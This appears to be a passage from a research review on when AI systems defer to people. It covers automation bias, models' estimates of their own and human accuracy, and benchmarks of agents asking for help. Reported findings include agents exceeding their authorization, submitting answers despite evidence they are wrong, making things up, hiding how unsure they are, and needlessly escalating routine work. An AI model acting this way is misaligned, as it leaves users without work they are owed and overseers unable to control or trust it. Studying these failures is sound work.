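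Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how people respond when AI advice is wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, and people could decline to answer any of them.

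In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and those who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Some participants also gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one.

| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment for accuracy | 35% | 27% | 38% |
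| AI answer shown, no payment for accuracy | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, payment for accuracy | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI answer shown, payment for accuracy | 7% | 14% | 79% |

Right answers also became much rarer with the AI, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right alone, as well as using it to fill gaps in their knowledge. With money at stake, people who saw the AI's answer lost an average of about 6.5 cents per question, while those who did not see it lost less than one cent. In another of the experiments, when people were not paid for accuracy, average confidence was 30 out of 100 among those without AI and 76 among those who could consult it.

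These results don't show how much harm AI advice does in ordinary use, where it is often right and following it may improve accuracy. The questions were all of one kind, and the stakes were small. But a human check is most valuable when the AI is wrong, and in this experiment people rarely corrected it. It also helps when a person admits to not knowing, because the system can then send the case to someone else.

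People may also check less when the AI's work looks finished. *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index*, in The Decoder, describes an analysis of nearly 10,000 conversations with Claude. Users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to verify facts when Claude had produced something like a document or a program. They may have checked the work outside the conversation, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments.

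People catch fewer of a system's errors when they tend to follow its answer. Suppose the system is right in 85 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a human working separately is right in 80, and their errors are independent. The human disagrees with 12 of the system's 15 errors. The two agree in 71 cases, and their shared answer is right in 96% of those. Now suppose the human sees the system's answer first and adopts it in 60% of the cases where they would have disagreed, the rate at which the analysts abandoned a stated preference. The human then objects to only about five of the 15 errors. The two agree in 88 cases, but their shared answer is right in only 88% of those, slightly above the system's 85% alone.

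The same habit also distorts the records a system learns from. If a hospital records a doctor's answer only after showing the doctor the software's, the doctor will appear to make many of the software's mistakes. A system trained on those records would underestimate how much the doctor could add by reading the scan separately, and might stop handing over the cases where a separate reading would help most.

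Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest asking for the expert's view before the agent gives a recommendation, or having the agent present the arguments for both options. Asking first does not by itself protect the expert's judgement, because the analysts who had already stated a preference still switched in most disagreements. But a system that records the expert's first answer can compare it with its own even if the expert later changes their mind.

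## Tests of whether language models know their own and people's abilities

Someone can ask a language model, in words, whether it will get a question right or whether a person would. If its replies gave good estimates of its own chance of being right (s) and the human's (h), the model could apply the full rule for handing over without a separate system trained on records. Researchers have mostly tested the two estimates separately.

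In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities large models gave to multiple-choice answers were reasonably close to how often those answers were right. They also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right.

### Answering or passing to a teammate

A model's statements about its own confidence are weak evidence of self-knowledge, because its training text is full of people sounding sure or unsure. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore tested models' choices. In the Delegate Game, a model first answers hard questions alone, to establish which ones it can answer. It then sees how a teammate did on other questions, and decides whether to answer each question in the game or pass it to the teammate, aiming for as many right answers as possible between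 them. The four question sets covered science and general facts, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form.

A model could do fairly well at this by using cues that anyone can see. If long questions are harder, passing on the long ones will help, even if the model can't tell which particular questions it can answer. Ackerman removed such effects with a partial correlation, which measures how closely the model's choices are related to its success after adjusting both for length, subject and other visible features. The maximum is 1, and 0 means that the choices reflect nothing beyond those features.

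The highest correlation for any of the 17 models on any of the four sets was 0.3. Leaving the visible features aside, suppose a model can answer 50 of 100 questions, keeps 50 and passes the rest to a teammate. With a correlation of 0.3, it is right on 65% of the questions it keeps and would have been right on 35% of those it passes on. If the teammate is equally accurate on every question, splitting the questions this way beats having either one answer them all only when the teammate's accuracy is between 35% and 65%. With a teammate who is right 50% of the time, the pair gets 57.5 right, compared with 50 for either alone. With one who is right 80% of the time, the pair gets 72.5, fewer than the 80 the teammate would get alone.

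In most cases, the model and the teammate together did substantially worse than the better of the two did alone. Only pairs with Claude Sonnet 3.5 ever did better, by 5.4 percentage points on one set and 8.6 on another.

Part of the problem was that models relied on misleading cues. Several were more likely to pass on factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Nearly 30% of the visible features that significantly predicted passing on a question were associated with questions the models were *more* likely to get right.

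Some models were also very reluctant to pass questions to the teammate, even when the teammate had been right every time in the record. GPT-5, which Ackerman tested in its non-thinking mode, was the most reluctant. Under the full rule, if the teammate is perfect and passing carries no penalty, a model should pass every question unless it is certain of its answer. Nearly all the models passed more questions to a more accurate teammate, so they responded to h to some extent. Ackerman suspects that the later stages of training give some models a habit of answering. A model that keeps a question it can't answer may therefore have had a usable signal of doubt but not acted on it.

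The score of 0.3 probably understates that signal, because whether a model answered correctly is a noisy measure of what it knows, and some models changed their answers between the first test and the game. When Ackerman compared the choices with how widely the model spread its probabilities over the possible answers, the partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models tended to do better, but the newest ones tested date from August 2025.

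### Hard for the model or hard for everyone

A model may predict its failures because it recognises questions that are hard in general. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to predict whether they could answer each question before trying it. On factual questions, the models' predictions largely agreed on which were hard and differed mainly in how readily each model predicted that it could answer.

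Moran and Whiting then looked at questions on which one model's self-assessment was yes and another's was no. If self-assessments reflected each model's particular strengths, the model that answered yes should usually have done better. After allowing for differences in overall accuracy, they found no appreciable advantage for that model. A model's self-assessments described another model's performance about as well as they described its own.

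Mathematics seemed to be an exception only because some models tried to solve the problem when asked whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, but it is still a legitimate way for a system to decide whether to hand over a case. Its drawback is the extra computation.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that lower confidence on hard-looking questions can make a model more reliable in practice without any self-knowledge. This lower confidence is enough for choosing which questions to hand over if the helper does equally well on every question, but people also do worse on hard questions. Suppose the model's chance of being right falls from 90% on an easy question to 60% on a hard one, and the human's falls from 85% to 55%. The model is 5 points better on both, so it should keep both, even if it is very unsure about the hard one.

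### Forecasts and decisions in coding tasks

Overconfidence affects what models decide to attempt. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of small programming contracts that paid $1 for success and deducted $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete half of them. A model would therefore earn nothing on average if it accepted every contract, and 50 cents per contract offered if it accepted only those it could complete.

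The models' decisions were roughly sensible given their estimates of success, but the estimates were too high. After seeing the results of its earlier attempts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 continued to accept too many and earned about nothing. Sonnet 3.5 had some ability from the start to tell which tasks it could do, and this ability didn't improve, but the model couldn't benefit from it while accepting nearly every contract.

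In another test, ten models estimated their chance of success after every step of a longer programming task. Only four separated successes from failures significantly better at the end than at the beginning, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Shaikh's small coding model, whose confidence came from signals in its output, improved a great deal over the course of an answer. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that a model's output may contain information about its progress that its stated estimates lack.

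People are not clearly better than language models at predicting their own performance. Barkan and colleagues cite research by Cash and colleagues in which models did this about as accurately as people, or more so. But according to Liu and colleagues, Cash and colleagues also found that models, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence afterwards based on how they had done.

The newest models in Barkan and colleagues' tests are GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old.

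### Forecasting whole kinds of task

In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) tested 27 open and six proprietary models that answer questions about images. These included more recent models such as GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers asked the models about their ability at whole kinds of task, such as counting objects or reading charts. A model that correctly identified chart reading as a weakness could hand over all chart-reading tasks without trying each one first.

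For each kind of task, a model received a one-sentence definition and two examples, and predicted how many of 100 new questions it would get right. The 26 open models that followed the required format predicted 84% on average and achieved 72%. Some of the strongest proprietary models underestimated their scores, Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18.

A model can estimate its average score accurately and still make large errors about particular tasks. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an average of 86% and achieved 87%. But it predicted its lowest score for finding details in high-resolution images, where it scored 94%, one of its best results.

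Kim and Moon then compared tasks two at a time, giving more weight to pairs with a large difference in accuracy. An open model's own forecasts identified which task it would find harder 52% of the time, close to chance, while the average accuracy of the other open models identified it 94% of the time. When asked directly which of two tasks they would do better at, the open models were right only 42% of the time. Other models' results are therefore a better guide to what an open vision model will find hard than its own forecast. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the only proprietary model whose forecasts beat the other models' average, by 85% to 70%, and it too fell to about chance when asked directly.

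The forecasts were no better about image quality or crowded scenes. Every open model underestimated how much worse it would do as the number of objects to count increased, and most overestimated the effect of blur.

### What answer probabilities reveal

When a model writes an answer, it gives a probability to each piece of text it might produce next. If it can't make out a blurred word, these probabilities may be spread over several readings, and the one it chooses will have a lower probability. These probabilities come from working on the actual image, whereas a forecast made beforehand is based only on a description and two examples.

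Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of each kind, without telling it whether it was right, and averaged the probabilities it gave its own answers. To test whether these averages reflected weaknesses peculiar to that model, they removed everything predictable from the other models' results and correlated what remained. The partial correlation was 0.26 for answer probabilities and 0.12 for forecasts. With all the available questions instead of five, it was 0.78 for GPT-6 Luna's answer probabilities, compared with −0.03 for its forecasts.

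Timing doesn't fully explain the difference, because the correlation was still only 0.13 when the open models stated their confidence immediately after answering. Kim and Moon conclude that the models have information about their weaknesses but lack a way to put it into words.

They also tested how useful the forecasts were for deciding which questions to hand over. A model handed over its questions one kind at a time, starting with the kind on which it had forecast its worst performance. A score of 0 means the order was no better than random, and 1 means it matched the model's actual weaknesses.

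| Basis for the order | Score |
|---|---|
| Forecasts of 26 open models | 0.02 |
| Forecasts of three models before training | 0.10 |
| The same three, trained on their own accuracy | 0.59 |
| The same three, trained on another model's accuracy | 0.49 |
| Average accuracy of the other open models | 0.84 |

Training helped, but training on another model's results helped nearly as much, so the models seem to have learned mostly which tasks are hard in general. Even the trained models did worse than a simple table of other models' results.

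This test used forecasts, so it doesn't show how well answer probabilities would do. Answer probabilities have little room to improve on the table, which already scores 0.84 out of 1, and a correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in a model's particular strengths. They could be more useful for a new kind of task for which nobody has results from other models. The test also counted every question passed on as answered correctly, which assumes a perfect helper, as the confidence-only rule does. It therefore can't show which tasks a person would do better.

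Models made better forecasts when Kim and Moon showed them 15 of their past answers to the same kind of question, each marked right or wrong. The average error fell from 22 percentage points to 12. The same answers without marks reduced it only to 19, so most of the benefit came from the marking.

### Training models to predict their accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy on topics held back for testing, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of training, because the researchers asked the models to state their confidence before training but read it directly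 from their internal activity afterwards.

The trained estimates combined two signals. On questions close to the training material, they followed how often the model was right. On less familiar ones, they followed how consistent its answers were. Yax and colleagues measure consistency from the probabilities a model gives to the M options of a question:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. If a model gives each of four options 25%, its consistency is 0. If it gives one option 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is about 0.88, whether or not the favoured option is right.

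Consistency is often a good guide to accuracy, because a model that knows an answer will choose it every time, but a model with a firm false belief is consistent too. When Yax and colleagues tested one of the models on unfamiliar medical topics, its estimates correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It gave high estimates for many questions that it consistently got wrong.

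So this kind of training can help a model hand over questions it is unsure about, but it helps much less with unknown unknowns, the errors a model makes with high confidence. Yax and colleagues argue that a model may be unable to detect such errors itself, because true and false beliefs can produce the same internal signal. They note that people's confidence in what they perceive also seems to follow consistency more closely than accuracy. A person may still catch the model's error, as long as they don't share the false belief.

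The models in this experiment were small, and they answered without working through the problem first. Larger models that reason before answering might detect some contradictions that these could not.

### Predicting what people find hard

Researchers have often used exams to test whether models can also estimate h, because examiners have records of how many candidates got each question right.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models questions and correct answers from four exams and asked how difficult each question was. They compared the estimates with students' results using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the questions in the same order of difficulty and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

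| Exam | Average of 21 models | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| English reading | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| College admission, reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| College admission, mathematics | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| All four | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

If the estimates and the results both roughly follow a bell curve, a model with a correlation of 0.28 identifies the harder of two random questions about 59% of the time, and one with a correlation of 0.13 about 54% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The averages include very weak models, such as the smaller Llama 2, which scored 0.04. But more capable models were not reliably better at this, since GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4.1 on everything except the medical questions.

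Li and colleagues attribute much of this to a "curse of knowledge". Able models rated most questions as fairly easy, and so overestimated the students. More than 90% of the models could answer 70% of the medical questions in the third that students found hardest. When the researchers told models to answer as a weak student would, the models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point.

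A question from an exam for physician assistants shows how this can happen. It asks which part of a patient's history rules out a copper contraceptive coil. The answer is Wilson disease, a disorder in which copper builds up in the body. The question is quick to answer for anyone who knows this, but other people will find it hard to work out and may choose a more familiar danger from the list, such as an earlier blood clot. The question's wording gives a model that knows the answer little sign that others will struggle.

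The explanation fits the overall level of the estimates better than their order. The weakest models produced the worst order, but they should have produced the best if knowledge alone caused the errors in the order.

### Newer models and the same exams

*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which had to label reading and writing questions as easy, medium or hard.

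| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions labelled easy | 55% | 96% |
| Medium questions labelled easy | 7% | 92% |
| Hard questions labelled easy | 5% | 57% |
| Hard questions labelled hard | 43% | 5% |

GPT-5.4 labelled almost everything easy, but it used that label less often for the hard questions than for the others, so its labels partly reflected the order of difficulty. Telling GPT-5 to play the role of a weak student raised its agreement with the actual difficulty levels from 0.14 to 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At least some of the error therefore comes from how the model turns the information it has into a label.

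Wang and colleagues trained a language model on about 1,000 questions whose difficulty was known from students' results. It judged difficulty about as well as the best of the much larger models, GPT-4.1. Its agreement with the actual levels was 0.63, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4.1, but the test used only 217 questions, so the difference may be due to chance.

In October 2026, newer models did better at ranking medical questions by difficulty. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, found rank correlations of 0.44 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.39 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the medical licensing exam, and 0.49 and 0.42 on the exam for physician assistants. A correlation of 0.44 corresponds to picking the harder of two questions about 65% of the time.

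This figure isn't comparable with the 0.13, which was an average over many weaker models and used all 667 of the licensing questions. Xiong and colleagues used only 201 of them, so few that chance could easily move a correlation by 0.1, so even the improvement on GPT-5's 0.36 is uncertain.

The newer models still rated questions as too easy. They placed each question on a scale from 0 to 100 by its rank in difficulty, so the average should have been near 50. Claude Opus 5 averaged 25 on the licensing exam and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 19, with no rating above 68. Xiong and colleagues then had Opus 5 write a guide to difficulty from hundreds of questions with known results. With the guide, its ratings were more spread out and averaged 39, but it ranked the questions no more accurately.

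Models seem to predict how hard questions are for people better when they compare questions in pairs than when they rate them one at a time. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, combined such comparisons by open models with those models' own attempts at the questions, and matched the results of Claude Opus 5 on both exams. Most of this performance came from the comparisons. Comparing had the opposite effect when vision models compared two kinds of task to predict their own success, so a format that helps models judge people may not help them judge themselves.

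Even a perfect ranking of how hard tasks are for people would not show where people do better than the model. *The Shared Word* (2026) compared people and models on Dutch word puzzles. Models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgements had got wrong. A system that handed people whatever looked difficult would have given them many of these puzzles, which they could not solve.

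### Combining the two estimates

A model's errors in estimating its own accuracy and people's accuracy can cancel out or add up. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time, each model below estimates this at 85%, and a human review counts as 0.02 errors. The first model overestimates its own accuracy by 12 percentage points, as the open vision models did on average, and the second underestimates its own by 18, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did.

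| | Model's accuracy | Its own estimate | Actual human advantage | Estimated human advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident model | 72% | 84% | +8 points | +1 point |
| Underconfident model | 88% | 70% | −8 points | +15 points |

The first model keeps cases it should hand over, and the second hands over cases it should keep. An organisation can find an error that is the same for every case by checking a sample of past answers, and can then correct for it. Errors in how a model ranks cases are harder to fix. When a model and a person find mostly the same cases hard, their chances of being right rise and fall together, and the difference between those chances may vary by only a few percentage points. Rough estimates of the two chances can then easily be wrong about which is higher.

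None of the exam studies measured this difference directly, and they tested students or candidates for a licence, whereas a hospital would hand cases to a practising doctor. Candidates may fail a question because they have not yet learned a fact that every specialist uses weekly, so the order of difficulty could be quite different for experts. If models base their estimates of experts on what students find hard, they may underestimate experts on routine specialist work, even though they overestimate students.

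An exam question also contains everything the candidate is supposed to use, whereas a doctor may have information about a patient that the system lacks. Exam results are averages over hundreds of people, so even a perfect prediction of them would not replace the record of the particular doctor on duty.

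## Tests of whether AI agents ask for help at the right time

An agent is a language model that takes actions over many steps, such as editing files or sending messages. It can have a useful sense of its own limits and still act badly on it. In the Delegate Game, some models failed to pass on questions they could not answer, even when their teammate had always been right. Agents can also hand over too much. *XYEval* (2026), a test of how agents respond to bad advice, includes a conversation in which an angry airline customer demands compensation for a completed flight and insists on a supervisor. The agent knows the airline's policy but needlessly transfers the customer to a human. Tests therefore have to measure what agents do as well as what they report about themselves.

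### Three reasons to ask

An agent may need to ask for help because it lacks information or permission, or because a person would do the task better. Suppose an agent is organising a party. It has to ask how many guests are coming, because only the user knows. It may have found the right venue but need permission to pay a £500 deposit. It may also leave haggling over the price to the user, if the user is better at it.

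The haggling is the only part that a human would do better. The guest list is side information, but the agent needs only one fact from it and can then continue alone. The agent needs permission to pay the deposit regardless of who is better at making payments.

Lower ability and missing information can be hard to tell apart. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that fails to craft a stone pickaxe. The agent may lack a rule (mining stone requires a pickaxe) or a strategy (dig down to find stone), and a human expert could supply either in a sentence.

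### Escalating decisions that people have already made

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who derived the cost threshold for asking a human, also tested eight models. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd workers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate more highly. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or "escalate" by handing the decision to a human.

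Most prompts included a hint with a stated accuracy, such as that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. By varying the hints, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This threshold ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that, by the researchers' fitted line, the model would escalate most of its predictions even if all of them were right. Closely related models could differ widely, with GPT-5-nano's threshold at 91%, 38 points above GPT-5-mini's.

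These prompts did not mention costs, so no figure was wrong in itself. But an organisation that switched models could see a large change in how many cases reached its staff.

The researchers then removed the hints. If a model escalated as often as it had when the hint stated 90% accuracy, they took its confidence to be 90%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with 80% confidence and 78% accuracy, but its confidence was 38 points too low on one type of loan application and 27 points too high on one type of comment. This measure treats doubt as the only reason to escalate, so a model that escalates less simply because no hint has reminded it of possible errors would also appear overconfident.

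Another test penalised an error four times as heavily as a request for help, so the models should have asked for help when their accuracy was below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62% of the time at first. Telling it the penalties raised this only to 64%, and letting it reason at length made no difference, but doing both raised it to 79%. With both changes, GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 87%.

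Training worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of asking. Its decisions became nearly perfect, even on films, which the examples didn't cover.

Without the hints, the trained model made up a figure for its own accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and made the right choice about 84% of the time. That 84% overstates its ability to judge when to ask. When an error is penalised 50 times as heavily as asking, the threshold is 98%, so any guess in that range leads the model to ask, which is nearly always right. At the 75% threshold, where the guess matters, only 48–68% of its decisions were right. The model had learned to apply the rule but could not estimate its own accuracy.

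In this test, a model should ask for help when its prediction is likely to be wrong. But the test doesn't compare the model's ability with the human's, because it treats the human as right by definition, as the derivation of the threshold does. Even a lender who turned away a reliable borrower counts as right, so the test can't identify cases in which the model should have kept the decision because the human would have done worse.

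Six of the models also faced dilemmas about whom a driverless car should save. They escalated 68–98% of these, and the hints made little difference. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju see this as appropriate uncertainty about questions with no agreed answer. The models may instead have treated these choices as ones they had no right to make, which would be closer to a lack of permission than to uncertainty.

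### Noticing what is missing

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice missing information. It uses 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps made by removing a fact, making one ambiguous or adding a contradiction. One task, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can ask questions of another language model, which simulates a human. If a question targets one of the gaps, the simulated human supplies the missing fact. Otherwise it replies that the question is irrelevant.

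The researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking and that at least one model could usually solve when given all the facts. Many of the gaps in the information appear only once the work has begun. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

With full information, the models solved 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. They solved 4–24% when they had to notice that information was missing and ask for it.

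The benchmark also scores the questions themselves. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of gaps it asks about. The score, called Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, but the agent's Ask-F1 score is only 14.5%, so an agent can't get a good score by asking about everything.

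| | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 56% | 18% | 28% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 25% | 34% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 48% | 43% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% | 49% | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 53% | 53% | 29% |

The two older GPT models failed mostly because they filled gaps with assumptions and continued instead of asking. Claude asked more, but it sometimes recognised a problem and did nothing about it. Trinh and colleagues examined 20 database failures in which Claude had pursued the wrong goal or made something up when it could have asked. In eight, it submitted its answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong.

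The low pass rates make the agents look worse at asking than they were, because an agent has to fill every gap to solve a task. Suppose an agent has a 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, independently. It then has a 14% chance of asking about all four in a single attempt, and a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 had a recall of 61% on the database tasks and solved 39% of them.

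Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it also gained points equal to the share of gaps it had found. Training improved its precision, recall and the number of tasks it solved. Training on database tasks also helped with programming, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something general about when to ask. However, each field had only 30 test tasks.

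The reward encourages the model to ask often. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 points plus another 0.25 at the end, while a wasted question loses 0.1. The model therefore gains on average by asking whenever a question has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap. That may be sensible if a colleague is nearby, but an organisation with busier staff would need a larger penalty.

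Newer models do much better. By December 2026, the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77%, Grok 4.7 at 76%, GPT-6 Astra at 65% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59%. These figures are unlabelled but appear to be the share of tasks solved. The best agents now do about as well with gaps in their instructions as the earlier ones did with full information.

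Some of the rise may come from changes to the test, since Claude Opus 4.6 now scores 38% instead of 24%. Even so, the leading model scores twice as high as Opus 4.6 does now.

In HiL-Bench, an agent should ask when it lacks a fact that it cannot find or guess. The simulated human always has the fact, answers at once and never does any of the work. A high score shows that an agent can notice when its instructions leave out something it needs, but not that it would recognise a task that a programmer would do better.

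### Asking for permission

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) treats missing information and lack of permission as separate reasons to ask. Each of its 156 short scenarios contains an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. For example, if a user asks an agent to clean up generated files, the agent might reasonably move a thumbnail image to the trash but ask before deleting it permanently.

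Three computer science students labelled the scenarios independently, and the majority label served as the reference. All three chose the same response in 79 scenarios, two of the three agreed in 70, and each chose a different response in the remaining seven. The labels therefore record what three people found reasonable, and Pochampally does not treat them as the truth.

Ten models agreed with the majority of students 51–73% of the time. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a simple rule to test how much this agreement shows. The rule checks for risky words and for phrases about missing information. It agreed with the students 69% of the time, more often than eight of the models. But the benchmark contains 48 pairs of scenarios designed to differ in one respect, such as whether a deletion can be undone. The rule's decision changed in only nine pairs, while the models responded as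 intended in 22 to 34. A policy can therefore score high on agreement while ignoring differences that should change its decision.

The models were least likely to take actions that nobody had requested. Every model was at least 78 percentage points less likely to take an action when the user hadn't asked for it than when the user had. The share of students' votes for acting fell by only 28 points, from 81% to 53%.

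Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks. The model had to carry out the instruction itself with simulated tools, and it could stop to ask the user a question. All ten models asked for permission less often than when they had judged a proposed action. The table shows six of the models.

| | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 13% |
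| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 4% |

The two Gemini models had agreed most closely with the students, but when they had to act, they asked for help the least often of these six. An organisation that chose an agent by its judgements alone could end up with one that rarely asks for help.

Some models asked less without acting more. For 29 of the scenarios, Pochampally also reports how often each model used the tool needed for the proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had judged that it should act 46% of the time, but used the tool 81% of the time. The three GPT-5.6 models and Claude Sonnet 5 used it slightly less often than they had judged they should act, and Claude Opus 4.8 used it about as often. For these five models, the drop in asking is weaker evidence of recklessness.

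The experiment also can't show why the models asked less. When they had to act, they chose their own action, answered in a different format and saw no mention of permission. Any of these changes could have contributed. Three of the models could follow clear rules. When a written policy settled whether to act or ask, they chose correctly at least 97% of the time.

Twelve DelegationBench scenarios plainly left out a necessary fact, and every model asked for it in all 600 trials. The early results on HiL-Bench look very different. DelegationBench gives a model the whole situation in a few lines and lists "ask for missing information" as a possible response, whereas in HiL-Bench the model has to discover the gap while working on something else.

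*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested whether agents exceed their permission. They exceeded it in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% of runs where they didn't. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, the subject and other factors, but it doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because an agent that asks in a particular run may also be more cautious in other ways during that run.

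In both studies, an agent should ask because the decision belongs to someone else. Neither study measured whether the user would have carried out the action better, and the result would not have shown who had the right to decide.

### Doubts during long tasks

It is harder to test whether an agent asks for help when it is less able than a person, because the agent has to judge whether its own work will fail. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested agents on long tasks. Halfway through, the agents estimated their chance of success at 77% on average, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. By the end, their average estimate had fallen to 65%. Doubts early in a task did not predict failure well. An agent this overconfident may keep a task even when a person would be much more likely to succeed.

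Agents can still be overconfident when they review finished work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a Gemini agent predicted success in 77% of completed tasks when it had succeeded in 22%. Asking agents to look for bugs, rather than simply to assess their work, tended to give the best estimates but did not eliminate their overconfidence.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model on whether its attempts at tasks, including simulated online shopping, had eventually succeeded. Before training, the model's confidence separated successes from failures little better than chance. After training, the AUC was between 0.68 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance.

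Most of this improvement came from recognising difficult tasks. The trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it would fail, but was much less able to distinguish a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Recognising a difficult task early lets the agent hand it over before wasting any work. But the same task may be difficult for the person too, and an agent may still continue without asking when it makes an unusual mistake on an easy task.

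### Comparing agents with people

To find out whether an agent hands over the tasks that people do better, researchers need to measure how well people do the tasks. Neither HiL-Bench nor DelegationBench does this, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume human performance rather than measure it.

*HAI-Eval* (2025) gave coding problems to 45 people and five language models. People working alone solved 19% and the models alone solved 0.7%. However, the researchers designed the problems to be hard for people or models to solve alone, and the models are now old. The study also didn't test whether the models would ask for help when they needed it.

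*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) measured how well people and models find out what a user wants. Each talked to a simulated user and then guessed which task the user had in mind. People guessed correctly 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for the median one. The test covered only five products, and the margins of error for people and the best model overlap.

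When the researchers then gave the models the human assistants' conversations, the median model's accuracy rose to 49.5%, and eight models did better than the people. So people were better at drawing out the information, while many models were at least as good at using it. On such a task, the best approach would be for a person to ask the questions and the agent to make the decision. A test that only lets the agent act or hand over the whole task leaves out this option.

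Current models can often compare a human's ability with an AI's when given figures for both. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) had 21 models play a manager who assigns projects to a human or an AI worker. The researchers gave the models each worker's accuracy and how much the human would enjoy the work. When the stakes were high, 11 of the models gave accuracy so much weight that enjoyment would almost never change their choice. GPT-6.1 Sol always chose the more accurate worker.

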